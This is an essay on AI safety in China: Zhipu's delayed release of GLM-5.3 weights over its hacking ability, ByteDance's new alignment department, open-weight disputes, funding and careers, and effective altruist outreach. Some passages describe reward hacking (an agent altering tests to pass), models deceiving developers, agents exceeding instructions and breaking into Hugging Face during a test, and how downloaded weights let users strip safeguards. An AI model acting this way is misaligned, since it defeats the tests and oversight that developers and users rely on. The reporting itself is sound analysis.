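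In May 2026 Concordia reported that the trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. A plausible reason is commercial. Customers and regulators notice when a chatbot explains how to make a poison, and a company can train the model to refuse. They are much less likely to notice that a model tends to deceive its developers, which is also harder to fix. The people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai two months later gave a similar account. They said that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which the laboratories already found burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

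The next update, on 12 August, was more alarming. Concordia reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen severalfold, which is at least twice the largest increase in the first report. Part of the rise may come from a change in measurement. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and new tests or a new scale could move the numbers even if the models stayed the same. A higher index can also come from greater ability, weaker safeguards or both. The rise is a good reason to look at particular models, but it is weak evidence that AI had become several times more dangerous since the spring.

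Late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Cyberattacks were the more immediate concern, and they first led a Chinese company to publicly delay releasing its model weights.

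### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced its latest model, GLM-5.3, and said it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before.

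Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer has a model practise tasks and rewards it for success. Zhipu deliberately included exercises in finding vulnerabilities, but it wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

The largest improvement was in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The score on ExploitBench, a test of this ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On a second test of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 with six hours for each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities only when it trained a new base model would have missed these improvements.

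Zhipu also claimed first place on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. That lead is about ten tasks out of 1,507, in a single run by the company itself, so it means little. Zhipu trailed by a wider margin on ExploitBench, where Fable 5 scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's service, where the company restricted the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Zhipu's computers, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The trained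 refusals come with the model, but people who have the weights can weaken them. Zhipu conceded in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The weights have since been released. By the time the model card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, other users had published 3 retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Zhipu's temporary precautions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A two-week delay can still help if defenders use it to repair software. Zhipu said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But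 volunteers would struggle to fix an average of nine flaws per project in two weeks, and many organisations are slow to install repairs.

### Safety staff and quieter changes

ByteDance took the most expensive step in October, when its AI research unit, Seed, told staff in an internal email that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The department absorbed the existing Responsible AI team and some people who worked on chat models. It will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and protective systems, train models for alignment, and monitor risks, including failures by AI agents and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

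Chinese companies had mostly handled such work within their general compliance departments, and Chinese media reported that Seed was the first frontier laboratory in the country to create a separate department for it. The placement matters because a compliance officer typically sees a model near the end of development and checks it against a list of official requirements, while a team inside the research unit can change how the model is trained.

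Seed also published a recruitment notice, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. It planned to hire ten researchers at first, from anywhere in the world, to work in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. They would work on subjects including automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools for monitoring and explaining what models do, and test environments for agents. Seed promised to work with universities and seek independent testing. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that Seed also said it would give the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

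If ByteDance keeps that last promise, it will matter more than the ten jobs, because a safety team that has to compete for scarce processors usually loses them to a product launch. ByteDance has told outsiders what to look for in a year's time. Several Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions made AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. The shortage is real, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips, and a company that got them could spend them all on a bigger model.

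It also gave a business reason for the department, saying that safety and alignment would decide whether companies could deploy models widely. An agent that books travel or edits a company's files is hard to sell if it exceeds its instructions. Some of this research also applies to more capable systems, which is encouraging for readers concerned about superintelligence, but companies would have less commercial reason to work on a danger that no customer has encountered yet.

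Chinese companies are also working on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its training reward without doing the task. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests. This is a small version of the alignment problem. In mid-October Concordia described how DeepSeek tries to reduce reward hacking by agents. To reduce it in GLM-5.3, Zhipu used a separate AI agent to grade attempts, and accepted the grader's verdicts only if the grader had approved a correct solution and rejected both an unfinished one and one where no work had been done. DeepSeek and Zhipu need this work to make their agents useful, whatever their engineers think about loss of control.

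Concordia AI reported that by the end of October, Moonshot AI had also limited the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, had released the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3, in July, so it faces the same difficulty as Zhipu. Tencent and ByteDance continued to contribute to safety papers led by universities and state laboratories, according to Concordia AI's list for early 2026.

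### The dispute over open weights

How much these precautions can achieve depends on whether Chinese companies keep giving their best models away. They do so largely for commercial reasons. Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so the companies increasingly depend on foreign customers, and a free model under a permissive licence is good advertising. Zhipu chose its licence to attract as many users and developers as possible, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, and its annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons.

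Supporters of open models also have arguments that go beyond sales. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Within days, Zhipu responded by presenting open weights as a guarantee of supply. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) explains that no government or company can switch off a model that customers run on their own machines, although the customers have to pay for the computers and do the safety work themselves. The national leadership makes a broader argument. In July Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported, and he has presented open AI as something China can share with poorer countries.

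The safety argument for openness is that defenders need strong tools as much as attackers do. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", Zhipu wrote when it announced GLM-5.3. A defender with the weights does not have to persuade a cautious company in another country that a request is legitimate. In July, for example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models prevented it from using them for this work.

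The case against releasing open-weight models is that a release can't be undone. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, its owner can restrict access the same day. The owner of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version, and people with bad intentions can keep using the old one. Giving attackers and defenders the same model may also favor attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The imbalance may be worse for biological weapons, because a human population can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched.

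Opinions differ on how close the danger is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", though OpenAI sells closed models that compete with it. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe kind of attack. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in an average of 20. That was reassuring about Kimi K3, but in Zhipu's tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, and the two models were released only a month apart.

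Beijing has tolerated open-weight releases so far. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. He points out that China benefits because its technology ends up in workflows around the world and the country appears generous while American companies keep even their older models closed. Webster's inference covers only those models, and officials could judge a more dangerous one differently.

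Chinese officials met AI companies in the summer to discuss possible export restrictions or licences for advanced models, perhaps including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted and describes the aim as keeping Chinese technology out of Western hands. Such controls could incidentally keep a dangerous model off the internet, but would not stop a company from deploying it inside China. Concordia told its readers that the new controls introduced in October were "not the end of open weight".

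Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, expects Beijing to ban clear misuse and explore risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, rather than impose a general ban. Such a system could keep the few most dangerous models closed and let most others stay open. Some American visitors to Chinese laboratories, writing for Lawfare, suspect that neither the Chinese nor the American government will be happy once anyone can download a powerful hacking tool.

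### Belief in AGI and in superintelligence

A company's willingness to pay for precautions depends partly on what it thinks it is building. Jacques Thibodeau, an alignment researcher, had the impression in November 2026 that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, that would help explain why their safety work focuses on hacking, weapons and unreliable agents. A system of roughly human ability could create all of these risks, and companies that expect nothing more powerful would see less need to prepare for a system that nobody could correct.

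What Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai supports him. People across the laboratories defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek was adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it considered them necessary for AGI, a fairly practical ambition. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, draws the same contrast in the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, describing an American preoccupation with building "almost machine god".

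Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the starting point, and that the ultimate goal was an artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. He enthusiastically presented this as a business strategy. So at least one of China's largest AI developers says it believes in superintelligence, and its example shows that this belief doesn't always lead to fear.

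Recursive self-improvement is a better test than the word "superintelligence", because companies' working practices reveal something about it. Zhipu used AI agents to build many of the practice environments in which it trained GLM-5.3, because its own developers could not make enough of them. For some tasks, the agents also designed the reward signals. Zhipu also reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, a test of how well an AI agent can train another model, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2. The company is using AI to help make better AI, but people still choose the goals and run the process, so this is a long way from an intelligence explosion.

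Nearly all of the researchers at Chinese companies whom the Lawfare writers met complained that they lacked the computing power to train and run their models. This shortage may explain why some researchers believe that AI will speed up AI research but doubt that this will lead to runaway progress. If they already have more ideas than they can test, they may not expect sudden, sweeping change from an AI that produces more ideas. This explanation is a guess about their motives, but it can be tested, because talk of superintelligence in Chinese laboratories should become more common if the shortage eases.

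## Who pays for safety research, and what careers it offers

People who want to work full time on severe AI risks in China can now apply to ByteDance, but funding for such work is hard to find outside the companies. In October 2026, Concordia's newsletter and ChinaTalk both discussed the field's finances. ChinaTalk concluded that independent AI safety in China has "basically no money", and considered this a bigger obstacle than Chinese optimism about technology or official suspicion of American warnings.

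Research has kept growing despite the funding shortage because university professors already draw a salary. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that the research groups are concentrated at universities. The shortage affects people without such an employer, and there are no good figures for how much support reaches them.

### CSAGI and the law on foreign nonprofits

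CSAGI, the self-funded alignment group that Lao Mein described in 2023, was in this position. According to Lao Mein, the group's founder, Zhu Xiaohu, could not navigate the Western nonprofit grant system. Lao Mein was more puzzled that Chinese effective altruists had not helped, and guessed that each side assumed the other would get in touch if money were needed. Even a foundation that knew and admired the group would have had trouble paying it, although Lao Mein's account suggests that an introduction from one well-connected person could have been enough.

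Since January 2017, the Overseas NGO Law has governed what foreign nonprofits may do in mainland China, and the police run the system. A foundation can either open an office or work through a Chinese partner. To open an office, it must first find a Chinese government body in the relevant field that agrees to supervise it, then register the office with the police and submit a plan of its activities for approval each year. If it works through a partner, such as a public institution or a registered social organisation, the partner obtains the approvals, files the project with the police and receives the money, and the project can last at most a year. The law forbids foreign nonprofits to pay Chinese groups or individuals for activities outside these two routes.

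Either route would be difficult for a group like CSAGI. An official who agreed to supervise a foreign foundation would be responsible for outsiders trying to influence research on one of China's most strategic technologies, and would have little to gain if it went well. A short project with a partner is easier to arrange, but the permission expires after a year, so a researcher can't build a career on it.

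The law quickly changed where Chinese nonprofits got their money. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, found that many had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years 80–90% came from inside China. ChinaTalk thinks the law may matter more for AI safety than China's rules on domestic charity, and doubts that Beijing would allow large foreign grants to Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks. This is because the law was partly meant to limit foreign influence, especially that of human rights groups, and grants for alignment research come under the same rules.

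Universities have more freedom to work with foreign partners, because the law leaves cooperation between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutes in science and engineering, to separate regulations. A Western laboratory can therefore work with a professor at Tsinghua more easily than a Western foundation can support independent researchers in Beijing. This favours the institutions that already produce most of the papers.

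Western funders also have a political reason to hold back. The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a foundation that paid Chinese AI researchers could expect accusations of helping a rival. These would be hard to rebut, because some safety research, such as work on reward hacking, also makes models more useful. It is unclear how often this worry has stopped a grant.

Meanwhile, Western funding for AI safety is growing fast. ChinaTalk estimates philanthropic spending at $250–600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion in 2027, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make more of their staff and investors rich. It also mentions Project Tailwind, a Coefficient Giving initiative, as a possible source of more ambitious work in the West. Unless some of this money lawfully reaches China, the gap between the Chinese and Western fields will widen.

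### What Chinese donors could pay for

China has enough private wealth to fund its own safety field. ChinaTalk cites a *Forbes* count of 539 Chinese billionaires, together worth $2.2 trillion, compared with 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. Dustin Moskovitz's role in the Western field suggests that one or two enthusiastic donors would be enough. American billionaires have about four times as much wealth as Chinese billionaires, but Americans gave 27 times as much to charity in 2023. They gave $557 billion, while Chinese charities received roughly $21 billion.

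Chinese giving also comes mostly from companies, which supplied 77% of it, while individuals supplied 22%. In the United States, individuals supplied 67%. Individuals gave about $4.6 billion in China and $373 billion in America, around 80 times as much. An individual can back a cause that others find eccentric, as Moskovitz did, but a company has to consider its shareholders, customers and regulators, so it has good reason to choose a school or a hospital.

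The 2016 Charity Law encourages the same choice. Chinese charities had grown rapidly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, and corruption scandals followed. The law gave charities a clearer legal status, tax incentives and rules for raising money, but it also requires them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 places charity work under "the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Officials wanted private money to support health care, education and poverty relief without creating independent organisations that set their own political agenda. An institute that published warnings about China's leading AI companies would be closer to one of those independent organisations than to a health or education charity.

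The law does not explain everything, though. About 10% of Chinese donations in 2023, roughly $2.1 billion, went to scientific research. That is several times what ChinaTalk thinks Western philanthropists spend on AI safety in a year. Among the country's largest philanthropists, 70% gave to education. A billionaire who worried about superintelligence could support both of these respectable causes by funding a professorship or doctoral places in AI safety at a leading university.

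The legal explanation accounts better for the lack of independent institutes than for the lack of donors. ChinaTalk describes the field's main problem as "not ideological but material", but the two are hard to separate when funding depends on what rich people believe. Moskovitz paid for American research because he found the argument for it convincing. General distrust of charities also discourages donations, since people who spoke to ChinaTalk off the record were reluctant to donate because of corruption.

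### State grants

The government is the obvious alternative funder. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, will support nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, and the number for young scientists will rise sharply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). Ordinary grants like these, made under headings such as machine learning or information security, probably pay for much of the safety research that Concordia counts.

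Such grants reach independent researchers only through an established institution. NSFC's 2026 application rules (*申请规定*) normally require applicants to belong to an approved host institution. Applicants also need research experience and either a doctorate, a senior professional title, or recommendations from two senior specialists in the same field. People in mainland China who have no job, or whose employer is not an approved host, can apply only for the general programme and one class of award for young scientists, and a host institution must still agree and sign a contract with them. Zhu could have tried this if a university had agreed to host him, but the rules would not have let CSAGI receive the money itself.

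Some state programmes support research close to alignment without using the word. *Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods*, a major state research plan, aims to fix deep learning's poor robustness, poor interpretability and heavy dependence on data. Robustness and interpretability are both on Concordia's list of safety topics. But the plan's guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), explains these aims mainly through mathematical questions, such as how well a trained network will handle data it has not seen and whether training settles on a stable result. It also calls for AI methods that help scientists in other fields. A team could use such a grant to study how models represent their goals, but it could also meet the guide's requirements without studying deception or loss of control.

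China's national programme for new-generation AI is more openly competitive. Its overall goal is world leadership in AI theory, technology and applications, although it also mentions laws and ethical norms. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the guide to its first open call of 2026, lists six tasks under four research directions. The first task is to build AI agents that propose scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. A larger system should be able to assign work to these agents automatically and run them with *anquan* (safety or security). Anyone concerned about AI that does research would see this as building part of the danger, with some attention to controlling it. Independent researchers are again at a disadvantage, because even subproject leaders need a doctorate or a senior professional title, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology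 Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

The most promising scheme funds research that ordinary reviewers would probably reject. In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), NSFC's information science department invited proposals for "major non-consensus projects" by 19 September 2026. A project has to be important, risky and so disputed among experts that it would struggle to get funding in the usual way. Grants generally run from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $150,000 to $1.5 million) for up to five years, with a possible extension for projects close to a breakthrough. Research on controlling systems more capable than people fits this description closely. The scheme is also evidence against the idea that Chinese science has no place for unusual questions. But it was open to the whole of information science, so alignment researchers would have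 to compete with unconventional proposals on chips, networks and other topics.

None of these schemes reserves money for frontier AI safety. Chinese experts have discussed setting a minimum level of funding for it, which would be more dependable for researchers than grants meant for other purposes.

Most of the steady jobs are in large public institutions. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the American think tank IAPS identified five Chinese counterparts to other countries' AI safety institutes: a ministry's think tank, a committee of the national standards body, two government-backed laboratories and an institute at Tsinghua. CnAISDA did not add another employer, because it has no separate budget or staff. Its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers.

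ChinaTalk considers the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee, arguably the most consequential safety body in China. Zhou Bowen chairs the group and also runs Shanghai AI Laboratory. His holding both posts shows how much influence safety work can have inside the system, and how few senior people do it.

### Spending on content and compliance

Far more people in China earn a living from AI *anquan* in its other senses. More than 6,000 companies have official approval to launch AI products, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Online vendors offer to handle the paperwork, and more formal outside firms specialize entirely in safety testing. Unlike research on superintelligence, this work has paying customers.

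In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says that the "overwhelming majority" of the hours companies spend on compliance go to political and social content. In 2023, before the procedure settled down, some companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules. Chinese companies therefore spend a lot on checking models before release, but most of that work, such as looking for forbidden answers about Taiwan, is not frontier safety research.

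Job titles and department names can hide the difference. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. The work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for the company's models. This department is separate from the alignment department that ByteDance's research unit set up in October, and adding the two together would greatly exaggerate the company's spending on severe risks.

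Compliance work could still help with severe risks later. Sheehan thinks China has built a regulatory system that could deal fairly smoothly with a new threat, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, if the leadership took it as seriously as forbidden content. The testers would need different questions and more technical skill, but companies already have procedures for testing models and reporting to regulators. Cybersecurity would probably benefit first, because officials and customers already pay to prevent break-ins. Customers seem less likely to pay for tests of whether a model might resist correction several years from now.

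### The case for paying people well

Lao Mein thought that good salaries would do more for the field than talks. To act on a talk, listeners have to take an unusual idea seriously and perhaps give up a secure career for it. Good pay removes most of that sacrifice, so people can join without first becoming altruists. If a respected engineer takes a well-paid job and gets to work on an interesting problem, friends and former colleagues hear about it and start to see the field as a normal place for talented people to work.

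The coworkers who told Lao Mein that they might switch to safety research for good pay give the idea some support. They weren't committing to anything, and because they work at smaller companies, they are probably not the researchers the biggest laboratories compete for. But their condition was pay, and they did not object to the subject.

The plan would be cheap. Lao Mein had in mind salaries of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so ten researchers would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year, before computing power and other expenses. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) repeats a report that ByteDance's pay for one researcher, Guo Daya, could average up to 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. That figure comes from unnamed sources and depends on the value of share options. It shows what Chinese companies will pay for the people they most want, though not what an ordinary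 engineer earns.

The table shows how many researchers' salaries each sum would cover for a year at Lao Mein's rates, if the money were spent on nothing else.

| Source of money | Dollars a year | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest typical "non-consensus" grant, spread over five years | 0.29 million | 3–6 |
| Lao Mein's plan for ten people | 0.5–1 million | 10 |
| Guo Daya's reported maximum pay | 14.7 million | 147–294 |
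| Western AI safety philanthropy, as ChinaTalk estimates it | 250–600 million | 2,500–12,000 |
| Chinese donations to scientific research in 2023 | about 2,100 million | 21,000–42,000 |

Ten salaries would take at most 0.4% of what Western philanthropists are thought to spend. If they have not funded these salaries, the researchers' need for a lawful employer is a more likely reason than the cost. A foundation in California can't simply put ten people in Shanghai on its payroll, and a Chinese charity would need officials to approve of its purpose. Lao Mein's plan works best if a Chinese company, university or state laboratory hires the researchers. ByteDance's ten new jobs will test a version of the plan.

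Even then, good pay might attract people who would leave when a better offer came. The salary at Lao Mein's upper limit would be about 680,000 yuan, which a company trying to build a more capable model could easily outbid for someone exceptional. Lao Mein would presumably answer that most professionals work for a living, and that an engineer who leaves after three years has still improved interpretability. This is convincing for well-defined technical problems, but less so for open-ended research on superintelligence, where a funder can't easily tell good work from bad and depends more on what the researcher cares about.

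### Careers at home and abroad

Steady employment may matter more to a graduate than a high salary. ChinaTalk's author met ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full time but were expected to get a "real" job eventually. Apart from poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of other positions, there was no established path. The author calls AI safety in China "more of a hobby", while people in San Francisco, Washington or London can make a very good living from it. This is one observer's experience, though it agrees with what Lao Mein heard from coworkers three years earlier.

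The university path also affects what people study, because grant rules favour doctorates and senior titles, and researchers generally need publications to get either. A doctoral student can build a new set of test questions or a defence against jailbreaks, compare it with earlier ones and submit the result to a conference within months. Research on how to supervise a superhuman system may take years and produce nothing that reviewers accept. Some Western students can escape this pressure by joining a small nonprofit, but a student in China would need an unusually patient professor or one of the few grants for disputed research. The lack of independent jobs may therefore have limited the range of Chinese safety research more than its volume.

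People who want to make a career of the less publishable questions have a strong reason to emigrate. The evidence that they do is mostly individual cases, such as Haoxing Du and the forum members whom Lao Mein found living abroad. Some of these people may have left for university, family or better pay and discovered AI safety afterwards, so their moves don't show that the lack of jobs drove them out, though it does give them less reason to return.

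Researchers who emigrate can still help the field in China. Du still found a large audience there, and someone who knows both a Western laboratory and a Chinese university could be one of the go-betweens Lao Mein says are missing. But a go-between who introduces students to the subject may have no jobs to offer them, and even some of ByteDance's first ten positions may be in California.

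## How effective altruists tried to reach people in China

Effective altruists noticed the shortage of go-betweens five years before Lao Mein complained about it. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Brian Tse, who later founded Concordia AI, wrote a guide for people who wanted careers connecting China with EA. They asked for a small number of specialists and advised against trying to win a large Chinese following. Later efforts mostly followed this advice, and people in EA still disagree about whether it protected the movement in China or stunted it.

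### The 2018 career guide

Todd and Tse wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* that Western EA organisations wanted advice about China, but could hardly find anyone who knew both the country and EA well, or who had contacts among Chinese experts. The organisations would struggle to use advice from someone who knew China but didn't share their way of thinking about problems.

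Todd and Tse guessed that EA needed at least ten people who had spent three or more years living in China or studying the relevant subjects. About four of them might work on AI. They thought thirty or more people would have to try the career seriously to end up with ten. The existing Chinese-speaking community had a WeChat group of around 100 members and meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei.

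Recruits could be Chinese or Western. They might spend a scholarship year at Tsinghua or Peking University or work for a Chinese technology company, and they would need to get to know EA organisations in the West. The guide warned that living in China could disqualify people from some Western government jobs, which may be one reason there were still few go-betweens.

The specialists' main job would be to inform Western organisations and build relationships with a few Chinese experts. The guide did not make training Chinese alignment researchers a priority. In 2023, Lao Mein wrote that five years of field-building had produced no field. Part of the explanation was that EA's main published plan for China had other priorities.

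### The case against translating quickly

Todd (2018), who had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese, explained why he was so cautious in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. His main worry was "lock-in", meaning that people's first impression of a movement is very hard to change. In its early days 80,000 Hours had promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. It later said many times that this was usually not the best choice, but people still associated 80,000 Hours with the idea.

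A mistake could do more damage in China, where the government censors what it dislikes and is wary of independent groups that organise citizens. 80,000 Hours thought that being blacklisted would be a nearly irreversible setback.

One mistake was the first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, which was a direct translation. According to Todd, its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign. It also sounded like a political ideology because it ends in *zhuyi*, the equivalent of "-ism", as the Chinese word for Marxism does.

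"Existential risk" was also hard to translate. One possible translation, 生存危机 (literally "survival crisis"), differs by one character from 生化危机 ("biochemical crisis"), the Chinese title of the zombie game series *Resident Evil*. A professor who used the term in a lecture on AI might remind students of zombies while they were deciding whether to take the subject seriously. A translator could choose another term, but would have to know Chinese popular culture to notice the problem.

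The available English books had a different problem. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, concentrates on charity and global health, but EA's leaders had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. A faithful translation would have given Chinese readers a picture of the movement that its leaders considered outdated.

Todd also thought that a few deeply involved people were worth more than a large audience. As an illustration, someone highly engaged might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter and use it ten times as effectively, achieving 100 times as much. For evidence he cited a survey of the EA community, in which personal referral was the most common way people had got involved and the media had played a fairly small part. One reader pointed out that EA had received hardly any mass media coverage, so the survey couldn't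 show how well such coverage would work.

He proposed that people who knew both cultures should create a local movement, starting with their friends and contacts. They might quote Mozi, who around 400 BCE taught concern for all people, where a Western writer would quote the philosopher Peter Singer. Once about 100 people had joined, the group could begin writing its own materials and test them privately before publishing them, preferably as books or podcasts.

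Experience in Germany gave this argument some support. A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in German-speaking countries, replied that early translations had left people there thinking EA was only about donating. Journalists also treated it as Singer's philosophy applied, and kept bringing up his views on infanticide. But another commenter considered Germany the most successful case of EA spreading in a language other than English, so a poor first impression had evidently not stopped it from growing there.

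David Moss, another reader, objected that most of the argument was about mass media and had little to do with translation. He said small groups wanted something to read together in their own language, and doubted that they could grow to 100 members without it. An organiser from the Czech Republic added that waiting is also risky, because a group's founders may lose interest or take other work, but agreed that China was an extremely difficult case.

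Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but suggested having professional translators prepare a small set of core texts. Wang acknowledged that this might be unnecessary, because the first recruits would probably be elite students and urban professionals who read English. Wang was more concerned about personal contact, the method Todd preferred, because, as far as Wang knew, the Chinese government closely watched recruitment by foreign social movements. Missionary friends had described police monitoring and occasional harassment about ten years earlier, and had kept their gatherings to under 20 people.

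Wang did not know whether the police would treat EA the same way. If they did, Todd's advice would have replaced one political risk with another. A Chinese publisher has to satisfy the authorities before it can sell a translated book, while private meetings arranged by a foreign movement look much more like recruitment.

Todd's advice may also have made people too cautious. One commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, later wrote sarcastically that Todd had been EA's most influential China expert, because his caution had delayed most translation for many years. Nobody can know what others would have translated otherwise, but the advice probably did discourage people. One student in Shanghai was the kind of local, bilingual volunteer that Todd's essay said EA needed. After following EA for two years and finding no groups in China, the student offered on the forum to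 start a national one with introductory courses in Chinese. Many readers voted the post down, and a sympathetic commenter guessed that Todd's essay was the reason.

By January 2022 Todd had come to favour expansion more. He stood by the argument for countries such as China and Russia, but wished he had emphasised that reaching new languages was very important. He thought EA should first find a capable team of native speakers and then invest heavily in it. In August that year Open Philanthropy advertised for bilingual people to translate web pages about AI safety and EA, although the languages may not have included Chinese.

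Todd's reasoning is much stronger against public campaigns than against reading material for people who are already interested, because a bad slogan can reach millions, while a clumsy translation in a reading group of fifteen misleads only its members, who can ask questions.

### Student and local groups

Todd named the Tianxia ("all under heaven") Fellowship in China as an example of the right approach. When Lao Mein looked at its forums in 2023, they were invitation-only and most members were expatriates. Requiring invitations lowers the political risk, but it also keeps out curious Chinese engineers who have no friends in EA.

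The best-documented group began in September 2022, when a student from abroad started a fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university. The eight-week course of readings and weekly discussions ran in two consecutive semesters. The organiser took advice on how to adapt it to China, called it the Arete Fellowship and left EA terms out of the advertising. The course gave slightly more attention to research and measurement than the standard version, because the students tended to question things and wanted the theory explained.

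In the second semester, 9 of the 12 fellows attended every meeting, and 11 said they would definitely recommend the course. About four pledged to give away 10% of their income or tried out the pledge, and about three later went to EA conferences. One strongly considered a career in AI safety. These are good results for a small class, though the organiser sent the final survey after the school year ended and got few replies. Several students said the readings were too long or had too much EA jargon, and one wanted more on AI.

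The fellowship never became an official student club. The clubs committee, whose members were all Chinese, was friendly but seems to have worried about foreign influence, because the group had close ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The university also pressed the group to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club, such as the philosophy club. The organiser thought the group would lose its purpose in a merger, and suspended the group indefinitely. The university's exchange programme, which sends students to other NYU campuses for up to two semesters, had already made it hard to keep organisers.

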